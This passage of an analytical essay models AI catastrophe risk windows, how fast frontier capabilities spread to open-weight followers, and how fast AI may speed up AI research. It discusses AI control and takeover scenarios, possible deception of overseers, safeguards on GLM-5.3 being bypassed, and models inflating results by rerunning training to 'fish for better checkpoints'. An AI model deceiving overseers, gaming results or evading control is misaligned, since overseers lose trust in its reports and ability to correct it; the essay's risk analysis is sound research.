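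By late 2026 they had put more weight on rapid progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They count alignment as only one of many defences and say that resilience must become central. In their view, then, solving alignment would not close the window. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, is much more worried but reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including an easier way to make dangerous technologies, and that this danger would remain even if no AI ever escaped control.

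### A window for each level of AI

Alignment may also come in degrees, and a method may be good enough only up to a certain level of capability. This is why Karnofsky doubts that there is a single method date. The same idea underlies a dispute about control, which means limiting what an AI can do even if it is misaligned, for example by monitoring it and restricting its access. Narayanan and Kapoor think control can work without alignment and needs no scientific breakthrough. The AI Futures Project thinks control suits the early stages, when AI is close to human level, but will fail later.

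The group borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a computer user's enemy is either Mossad (Israel's intelligence service) or someone else. A good password is enough against anyone else, but nothing helps against Mossad. Organizations that do face an enemy like Mossad, such as the CIA, also have to make sure that their own agents are loyal. By this analogy, improving the old kind of protection won't be enough for stronger AI, which requires a different kind.

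Each level of AI then has its own window, which opens when somebody can build AI of that level and closes when protection against it is in place everywhere. If h is the yearly hazard from an unprotected level and g is the number of years it stays unprotected, the total hazard is a sum over levels:

H = h₁g₁ + h₂g₂ + h₃g₃ + …

The risk is 1 − exp(−H), as before. Suppose there are five levels, with hazards of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 percent a year. Researchers need six months to protect the world against each one. They can't start on a level until it exists and they have finished the previous one, and people keep using the systems at every level in the meantime.

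| A new level arrives every | Fifth level stays unprotected for | First opening to last closing | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 months | 8.5 years | 27% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 27% |
| 3 months | 18 months | 2.5 years | 55% |

The top row shows five separate windows with 18 months of safety between them. In the middle row the windows join into one, but the risk is the same as in the top row because each level is unprotected for the same time. In the bottom row new levels arrive faster than researchers can deal with them, so each level stays unprotected for longer than the one before, and the most dangerous level stays unprotected the longest. The total time from the first opening to the last closing is a poor guide to the danger here, since it is longest in the top row, which is one of the two safest.

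The most important assumption is that work on a level can't begin early. If researchers could prepare protection for the next level during the quiet 18 months in the top row, the later gaps might disappear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers hope of this in computer security, where it describes managing threats from the newest models as crucial preparation for the next generations. It is less clear that experience with one level carries over to the next in alignment, because a stronger system may be able to deceive its overseers in ways a weaker one could not.

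If new levels of AI capability never stop arriving, there will always be another window, and the hazard will continue. The world can survive indefinitely only if the total hazard, summed over all levels, is finite.

### Harm that starts inside the developer

Slow diffusion protects people only from harms that depend on AI being widely adopted. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can do damage without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) treats biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk, and a single group acting alone could use one. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the group would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make these harder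 to obtain.

The same concession seems to apply to a misaligned system, which could act as soon as its developer runs it, before any hospital or bank has bought it. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to be among the most important users of advanced AI, along with governments and armed forces. The companies know how to use their own models, face little regulation and have strong reasons to use the newest one for research.

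Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, correctly, that a developer also decides how much power to give its system. But in the tests that led to the 2026 break-ins, the models had internet access that nobody had meant to give them. Their view that control is fairly easy therefore has to hold inside a hurried AI company, where an outside regulator may see very little. They recognise at least part of this problem, having agreed with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

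Narayanan and Kapoor also say in their guide that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. A reader convinced by their argument about jobs has learned little about whether a misaligned system could do irreversible harm.

### A slow hazard still adds up

Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right that risk arrives gradually. The yearly chance of catastrophe might rise steadily from zero to 1 percent over 30 years, as AI spreads. The total chance of catastrophe over those years is 14 percent. If the yearly chance then stays at 1 percent for another 50 years, the total reaches 48 percent. If resilience instead brings it steadily back to zero over the next 30 years, the total is 26 percent, the same as for a 30-year window at a constant 1 percent. The danger would have no clear start or end, but the total risk would still depend heavily on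 when the yearly chance starts to fall.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 1 percent. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and research might show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled whether it would. They also think estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models.

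The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider speculative, has the same problem. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The reply is fair. A chance that the hazard is zero also lowers the risk without removing it, so an even chance would cut the 26 percent to 13 percent. That chance makes research that could settle whether the hazard is zero very valuable.

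### What would count as evidence

High test scores would not be good evidence for either side, since the joint statement published by Asterisk already said AI might match or beat experts on the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. A better test is whether anyone builds what the statement calls "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, including adapting to new situations, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view has failed or is no longer useful if somebody develops and deploys such a system within a decade. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly without people. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether it can. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

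Serious harm from a system that only its developer had used would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risk depends on how widely AI is adopted. Their view would gain support if capabilities kept rising for years while accidents stayed local and outside checks kept working. They have also predicted that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. It would be more worrying if the prediction about persuasion clearly failed, because a persuasive system could talk people into giving it power.

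Researchers could test whether windows repeat by applying an existing safety method, unchanged, to each new generation of AI. Repeated failures would support the view that each level of capability has its own window. If the method kept working over several large jumps in capability, a single closing date would become more plausible, though a system that behaves well only while people can still stop it would also pass these tests.

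## How fast the ability to build dangerous AI spreads

Nobody appears to have built dangerous AI yet, so nobody can count the actors able to build it. The closest substitute is evidence from ordinary AI: how many companies can build a model close to the current best, how long the followers took to catch up, and how fast costs have fallen.

### Who is near the frontier

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026, and that Google was closer to the top than it had been since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A November issue reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had since set a new record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

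Seven other developers have recently been level with these three or within roughly eight months of them.

| Country | Best models closed | Best models open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI | Amazon |
| China | Alibaba (some models are open) | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek |

Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own chips. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and customers send it requests.

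Some of these placings are out of date. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored about as well as models OpenAI and Anthropic had released two months earlier, while Alibaba's best model was five to eight months behind. xAI's Grok 4 matched the best models when it came out in July 2025. The total also depends on the cut-off. The newsletter Interconnects AI counted only four substantive providers of closed models in 2025, but described the open-weight field as far more crowded.

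There are ten developers, but many more actors can run their models. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, every group with enough chips can run it the same day. A group that downloads dangerous AI adds actor-years just as a group that builds it does, so one open release could add more actor-years than several new developers.

### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the open-weight lag on an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

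The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on October 23, so Moonshot was 52 days behind as a builder. On another index from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, the model ranked second that day, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

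Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a leader keeps a model private for four months and a follower releases its own immediately, a measured lag of three months means an actual lag of seven.

Other estimates use different tests:

| Estimate | What the tests cover | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
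| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's general figures are averages on its index. The furniture test, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, checks whether a model can reason about what it sees. The latest hacking figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used a cybersecurity version of the index. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that version.

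*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks.

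The lag shrank a great deal before 2025. By SemiAnalysis's scoring, open models took about 20 months to match GPT-3.5, catching up in July 2024, but only seven months to match GPT-4o. There has been no clear trend since then. AISI's hacking lag has narrowed, while Epoch's general lag rose from three months to four. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, but Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at release and Llama 3.1, from July 2024, only 71. A lag of roughly three to seven months, depending on the test, fits the record better than a steady decline.

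### The cost of running AI and the cost of training it

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

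The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary with the test, and those cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the fall comes from companies selling at a loss. An actor running a downloaded model on its own chips gets no such subsidy, so its costs may fall more slowly.

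All of these are costs of running a model that already exists. A builder has to pay the full cost of training the model before running it. Training a small model on more data raises the training cost, but the result can match a larger model and cost less to run. Developers have been doing this. According to Epoch AI, the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. So the 13-fold figure is mainly relevant to how many actors can afford to *run* dangerous AI once somebody has released or leaked it.

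For training, the useful measure is how much less computing power a builder needs each year to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that better algorithms halved the requirement about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. A 3.5-fold reduction each year falls within that range. The table applies several rates to a training run that costs $1 billion today, ignoring any fall in chip prices.

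| Halving time | Yearly gain | Cost after 2 years | Cost after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | $305 million | $51 million |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | $125 million | $5.5 million |
| 6.6 months | 3.5-fold | $82 million | $1.9 million |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | $36 million | $0.24 million |

If a dollar also bought 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before, the $1.9 million would fall to about $350,000. But the cost of the final run excludes salaries, data, failed runs and the experiments a developer uses to decide what to train.

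The range matters far more over five years than over two. After two years, a company would still need tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at any of these rates. After five, a large company or a few wealthy individuals with the right skills might be able to afford the cost.

Newer models offer a rough check. In the data behind Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored slightly above the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with about a tenth of the training computation. It came out 15 months after GPT-4 first appeared, which implies that the computation needed for a similar score fell about sixfold a year. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and developers may have tuned the newer model to the kinds of question used in tests.

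### Two effects of better algorithms

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of better algorithms in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect lets more actors afford a given level of capability, and the performance effect lets each actor get more capability from the computing power it already has. The actors with the most computing power benefit from both, so they will usually be the first to discover a new capability, including a dangerous one.

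Suppose a leader can spend $10 billion on a training run and a follower can spend $100 million. If algorithms become 3.5 times more efficient each year, the follower reaches the leader's original level after about 3.7 years. But if the leader has the same algorithms and still spends $10 billion, its run then achieves what would have taken $1 trillion at the original efficiency, so the follower is still a hundredfold behind.

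Leaders are also spending more. If a leader's budget grows fourfold a year while algorithms improve 3.5-fold, the effective size of its training runs grows 14-fold a year, compared with 3.5-fold for a follower with a fixed budget.

The same trend in algorithms can support two views of the window. People who expect it to be long and dangerous usually focus on the access effect, while people who expect the leaders' stronger systems to keep weaker ones in check give more weight to the performance effect.

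### What slows the spread

The most obvious obstacle is the cost of staying at the frontier. A summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Only some of this pays for training, but few companies could spend as much. If the first dangerous AI needs a similar budget, the next few developers to build one will come from that small group.

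Computing power is also concentrated in one country. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese-made chips have not filled the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

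Chip limits have so far had surprisingly little visible effect on the lags. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a ninth to a twelfth as much computation to train as GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Chip limits may have a bigger effect on what a developer can do with a finished model, such as running many copies or serving many customers. That could matter a great deal if AI comes to do most AI research, since a developer with fewer chips could run fewer AI researchers.

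The supply of chips is also growing. The computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. If total capacity grows at a similar rate, a 10 percent share will soon be larger than the whole world's supply was when today's models were being trained.

Secrecy delays the spread of dangerous abilities somewhat. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected users, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. This shows that restricting access to one company's model doesn't stop another company from developing a similar ability, though it doesn't show how long that would have taken if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

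Skill is harder to measure, but Amazon's position suggests that it matters. Few companies have more money or more chips, and Ergo still came out 175 days behind. A company can't buy experience with training runs as quickly as it can buy computing power. A newcomer who can afford the $82 million run in the table may therefore fail or need several attempts.

### What speeds it up

Trailing developers can train their models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and gain some of its abilities without having its developer's methods or weights. Developers also publish their methods. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described how it had trained the model, which Epoch AI judged to rival OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Other companies could then copy a working approach without paying for the experiments that led to it.

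Both routes depend on what the leaders, or other followers, make available. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so if the first company to build dangerous AI used it only internally, rivals could not train on its answers and might take longer than the recent three to seven months to catch up. They would still have every method published earlier, and would probably soon hear that something important had happened. Leaders now sell their best work to anyone who pays, so the lag for dangerous AI could be different from today's lags.

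Theft of a model, by contrast, can close a gap overnight. No one could predict it from trends in costs or test scores, and even a thief with few chips would be one more actor able to run dangerous AI.

Once a model's weights are public, hardware is the remaining limit on who can run it. The largest open models have around a trillion parameters, which take about a terabyte of memory at one byte each, far more than a home computer's graphics card holds. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that continued, an ability would spread from one company to several within months, and to anybody with a good gaming computer within a year or so. It might not hold for dangerous AI if such a system must be very large or run for a long time on many chips.

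### From test scores to dangerous capability

Followers may do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar problems. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If training on public tests or similar material explains the difference between these figures, the private figure is the better guide to dangerous AI, because nobody can train a model on taking over the world beforehand.

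The hacking results suggest the same. In 2026, open-weight models were about four months behind in general ability and about six or seven months behind in hacking, and the gap was bigger on AISI's longer attacks than on its short tasks. To disempower humanity, a system would have to carry out long plans in unfamiliar conditions, where followers seem weakest. But AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. It also couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

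CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 followed only a few months later, and a controlled test by Epoch AI showed that its ability extended beyond exam questions to attacking real software. The model studied security fixes that developers of the web browser Firefox had published but not yet sent to users, worked out which flaws the fixes repaired, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

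Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI, which sells no models, similarly found that the safeguards on earlier open-weight models did little to stop it. So a follower may be more dangerous than a leader with the same ability. A company that releases a model's weights also can't take them back if it later finds a fault.

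The ability can spread without immediately causing great harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from the start, because there was little public sign of damage a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed later that month. Lambert largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but said he was nervous about it. He pointed out that an attack takes several steps. Somebody using the Firefox exploit, for example, would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

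His point is a good reason to expect some delay before people misuse a new capability, but it is less reassuring for a misaligned system, which might carry out all the steps itself.

### Five followers in two years

A fair check on Yudkowsky's guess of five followers within two years is to measure how long five other developers took to match past models that were clearly ahead when they came out.

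OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic matched it in early 2024, Google by May and Meta in July. xAI and the French company Mistral followed by December, and DeepSeek and Alibaba by the end of January 2025. Five companies had thus matched GPT-4 within 21 months, close to Yudkowsky's guess.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, five other companies passed it in less than nine months: Google in November, Anthropic in February, and Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba in April. Alibaba's model scored only a fraction of a point higher, well within the margin of error. Z.ai's best model was almost exactly level with GPT-5.

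GPT-5 also had a smaller lead over its rivals at release than GPT-4 did, which explains part of the difference. Still, two years now looks slow for ordinary AI to spread. If the number of actors in the worked example rose from one to six in eight and a half months and then stayed there, a two-year window would contain about 10 actor-years instead of 7, and the risk would be 40 percent instead of 30.

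Both counts begin with models that their developers sold to the public, and nearly all the followers were already large AI companies, so the counts are better evidence about the first five followers than about the fiftieth. For later followers, costs and open releases matter more. If the number of actors who can afford a training run doubles whenever its cost halves, and costs fall 3.5-fold a year, one actor becomes 12 after two years and about 500 after five. Costs would have to fall only about 2.4-fold a year to reach Yudkowsky's figure of six actors after two years.

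Open weights could give many more groups a dangerous model much sooner. Kimi K2.6, one of the models that passed GPT-5 in April 2026, was open-weight, so anyone with enough chips could run a model of that level within nine months of the first. If a hundred groups each ran a dangerous model for a year, with the worked example's hazard of 5 percent per group, the combined risk for that year would be over 99 percent if the individual risks were independent. They would not be fully independent, because the groups would start with the same weights, and if the original model was safe, most of the copies might be too. But each group could retrain its copy, and any one of them could make a safe model dangerous.

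## How fast AI could speed up its own development

The lags measured so far come mostly from a period when people did most AI research. If AI takes over that work, the leader might get from the first dangerous system to one that can stop every rival before the next company catches up. But the leader might speed up only a little if research soon hits limits that extra researchers can't remove.

### The feedback loop

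AI improves through hardware, meaning more and better chips, and through software, meaning algorithms and training data that get more out of the same chips. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a developer can use a better algorithm in its next training run. Forecasts of a very fast takeoff are therefore usually about software. In these forecasts, AI systems find better algorithms, the algorithms produce better AI systems, and those systems do more research.

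Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how many times software capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, a number usually called r.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the amount it does each month is proportional to its capability. Doubling the total effort a second time takes twice as much work as the first time. If r is 1, the first doubling makes the AI twice as capable, so the second takes as long as the first. If r is 2, the first doubling makes the AI four times as capable, so the second takes half as long. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

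| r | Second doubling takes | First four doublings take | Software gain over the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 43 months | 4-fold |
| 1 | 6 months | 24 months | 16-fold |
| 1.5 | 4.2 months | 15 months | 64-fold |
| 2 | 3 months | 11 months | 256-fold |

If r is 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 12 months, so a physical limit would have to stop the process. If r is below 1, capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Even then, replacing a few thousand researchers with millions of AI copies could bring a burst of progress before the slowdown.

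Nobody has measured r for AI that does its own research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the technical supplement to *AI 2027*, works through two examples in which r is about 2.3 and about 4, counting doublings in AI's research productivity. The lower figure is close to researcher Tom Davidson's 2022 best guess of 2. Both examples start from guesses about how long people would need to reach certain milestones, so the results reflect the forecasters' beliefs more than the true value of r.

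### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a million AI systems did this research on the chips that a few thousand people used before, they would spend much of their time waiting for results.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed in early 2025 that OpenAI used about half its computing power for experiments, a quarter to serve customers and a quarter for big training runs. He imagined that a company with fully automated research might use three-fifths for experiments and a fifth to run its AI researchers. On those figures, turning away nearly all its customers would increase the company's computing power for experiments by only a fifth.

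A simple model treats labour and experiments as equally important:

research speed = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

In this model, with a fixed supply of chips, a hundred times more labour makes research only ten times faster. The threshold for r also rises from 1 to 2, because capability has to quadruple to make research twice as fast. At an r of 1.5, each doubling of effort takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, whereas progress would speed up if labour were all that mattered.

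AI could also make better use of the chips by finding bugs before an experiment starts, ending failing experiments early, or getting the same answer from a smaller experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an AI able to do all of a company's coding would speed up coding about a hundredfold, but algorithmic progress only about fivefold.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of how much AI that does all the research would speed up progress relies on thin evidence. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that research would go 60 percent as fast with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for work at the frontier, and to 22 percent for a thirtieth of the computing power. Researchers who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their own work, so they make progress about seven times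 faster (30 × 0.22). Kokotajlo and Lifland raised this figure to account for having more copies, all as good as the best human researcher, and lowered it for the copies' shared blind spots, arriving at a speedup of about 26 times. Another method, which multiplied the separate benefits of automation, gave 417 times, but they set it aside largely because it felt too high.

### Forecasts of takeoff

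Kokotajlo and Lifland divide takeoff into four milestones, each with a research multiplier like OpenBrain's in *AI 2027*. To date the milestones, they assume that the first arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power for training never grows.

| Milestone | Research multiplier | Median date (80% range) | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder, but faster and cheaper | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
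| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human researcher | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years |
| Superintelligence: far better than people at every mental task | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – |

The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Suppose researchers need 10 years of work, at the 2025 pace, to build an AI as good as a typical researcher at the company, and 5 more to match the best one. That second step increases total effort by half, from 10 years to 15. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the next step as twice as large, so total effort has to increase by half two more times, first to 22.5 years and then to about 34. This would take people 19 more years, but their simulation gives a median of about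 four months because AI does the work at 25 to 250 times human speed.

The median for the whole takeoff is about a year, but the last range runs from three months to more than 70 years. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected slower progress. Their medians were about seven months for the first step and a year for the second, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's four months or so for each. In December 2025 the two published a new model of timelines and takeoff. They also added a warning to the old forecast that it relied substantially on intuition and was highly uncertain.

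Greenblatt's median forecast, also from early 2025, was that in the year after AI fully automates AI research, algorithmic progress would cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of 100,000 to a million. At a 3.5-fold gain each year, that much progress would take 9 to 11 years. But his 25th percentile forecast was for progress barely faster than before, most likely because of a shortage of computing power for experiments. He gave full automation a 25 percent chance of happening within four years and a 50 percent chance within eight.

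William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, make the broader claim that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. A century in five years would be 20 times the normal speed. Their claim covers technology in general, including fields that need laboratories and factories, so better software alone would not achieve it. This matters for the window because a leader may need new weapons or defences as well as better AI before it can stop its rivals.

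### Two tests that point different ways

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday by mid-August. People still chose the priorities and judged the results. They had also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

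In a second report in November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed three-quarters of the time at writing code for running finished models.

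*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave models a whole research project. Each model had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the model had never seen. It had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 devised a method that did not improve performance.

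Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would have to check such work carefully, which would use up some of the time automation saves.

The results differ partly because OpenAI counted separate tasks that researchers had already defined and whose outcomes they could check. In Epoch AI's test, the model had to choose an idea, carry it out, interpret the results and decide what to try next. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also reports that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, but that in much research it is hard to verify. In the study it summarises, agents did all the engineering without help, but experts rejected the results.

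OpenAI's October figure also reflects newer systems than the two in Epoch AI's main test. Epoch AI tried newer models too, but they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method but still did not match the original, so finding a good idea was not the only difficulty.

Both results can be right. Suppose AI does half of a project's work ten times faster and the other half goes at the old pace. The whole project then goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would only go twice as fast. Help with well-defined tasks can therefore speed up a company noticeably, but a 25-fold speedup requires AI to do nearly all the work, including the parts it failed at in Epoch AI's test.

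### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The best measurement of the overall effect comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

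The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analyses the test scores. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A twofold speed-up in overall progress implies a larger one in research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, goes through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

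1. Progress comes from software and from growth in computing power, and AI has so far sped up only the software. To double the total, software has to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the square-root model, that requires four to nine times as much research labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so by now the figure may be about ten.

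Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's terms, though, the research multiplier is only the two to three in the first step, about half of what they expect from a superhuman coder. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that this puts events several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

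A single jump in speed does not prove a feedback loop. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. The cause then seems to have been training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later.

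METR partly agrees, since its account gives other causes a larger role in late 2025. The dispute is about what keeps progress fast now, and METR's reasons are redacted. Future test scores could help settle it, because a one-off improvement in training would leave progress at a steady new rate, while a feedback loop with a high enough r would keep raising the rate.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), also from METR, reports a controlled experiment in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure leaves out whatever help the older model already gave. The experiment was also a small pilot, on a task with a clear score, where AI tends to do best.

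Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests of this kind exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He looked at the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Extrapolations from benchmark scores gave lengths 33 times those OpenAI had recorded in its own research, and *AI 2027* had implied lengths 111 times as long. The lengths inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than either source predicted. Researchers giving better agents harder work could explain part of the slow growth, but a 33-fold gap is too big to dismiss that way. The gap is a good reason to doubt forecasts that treat benchmark scores as a measure of research ability.

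### What a lead is worth

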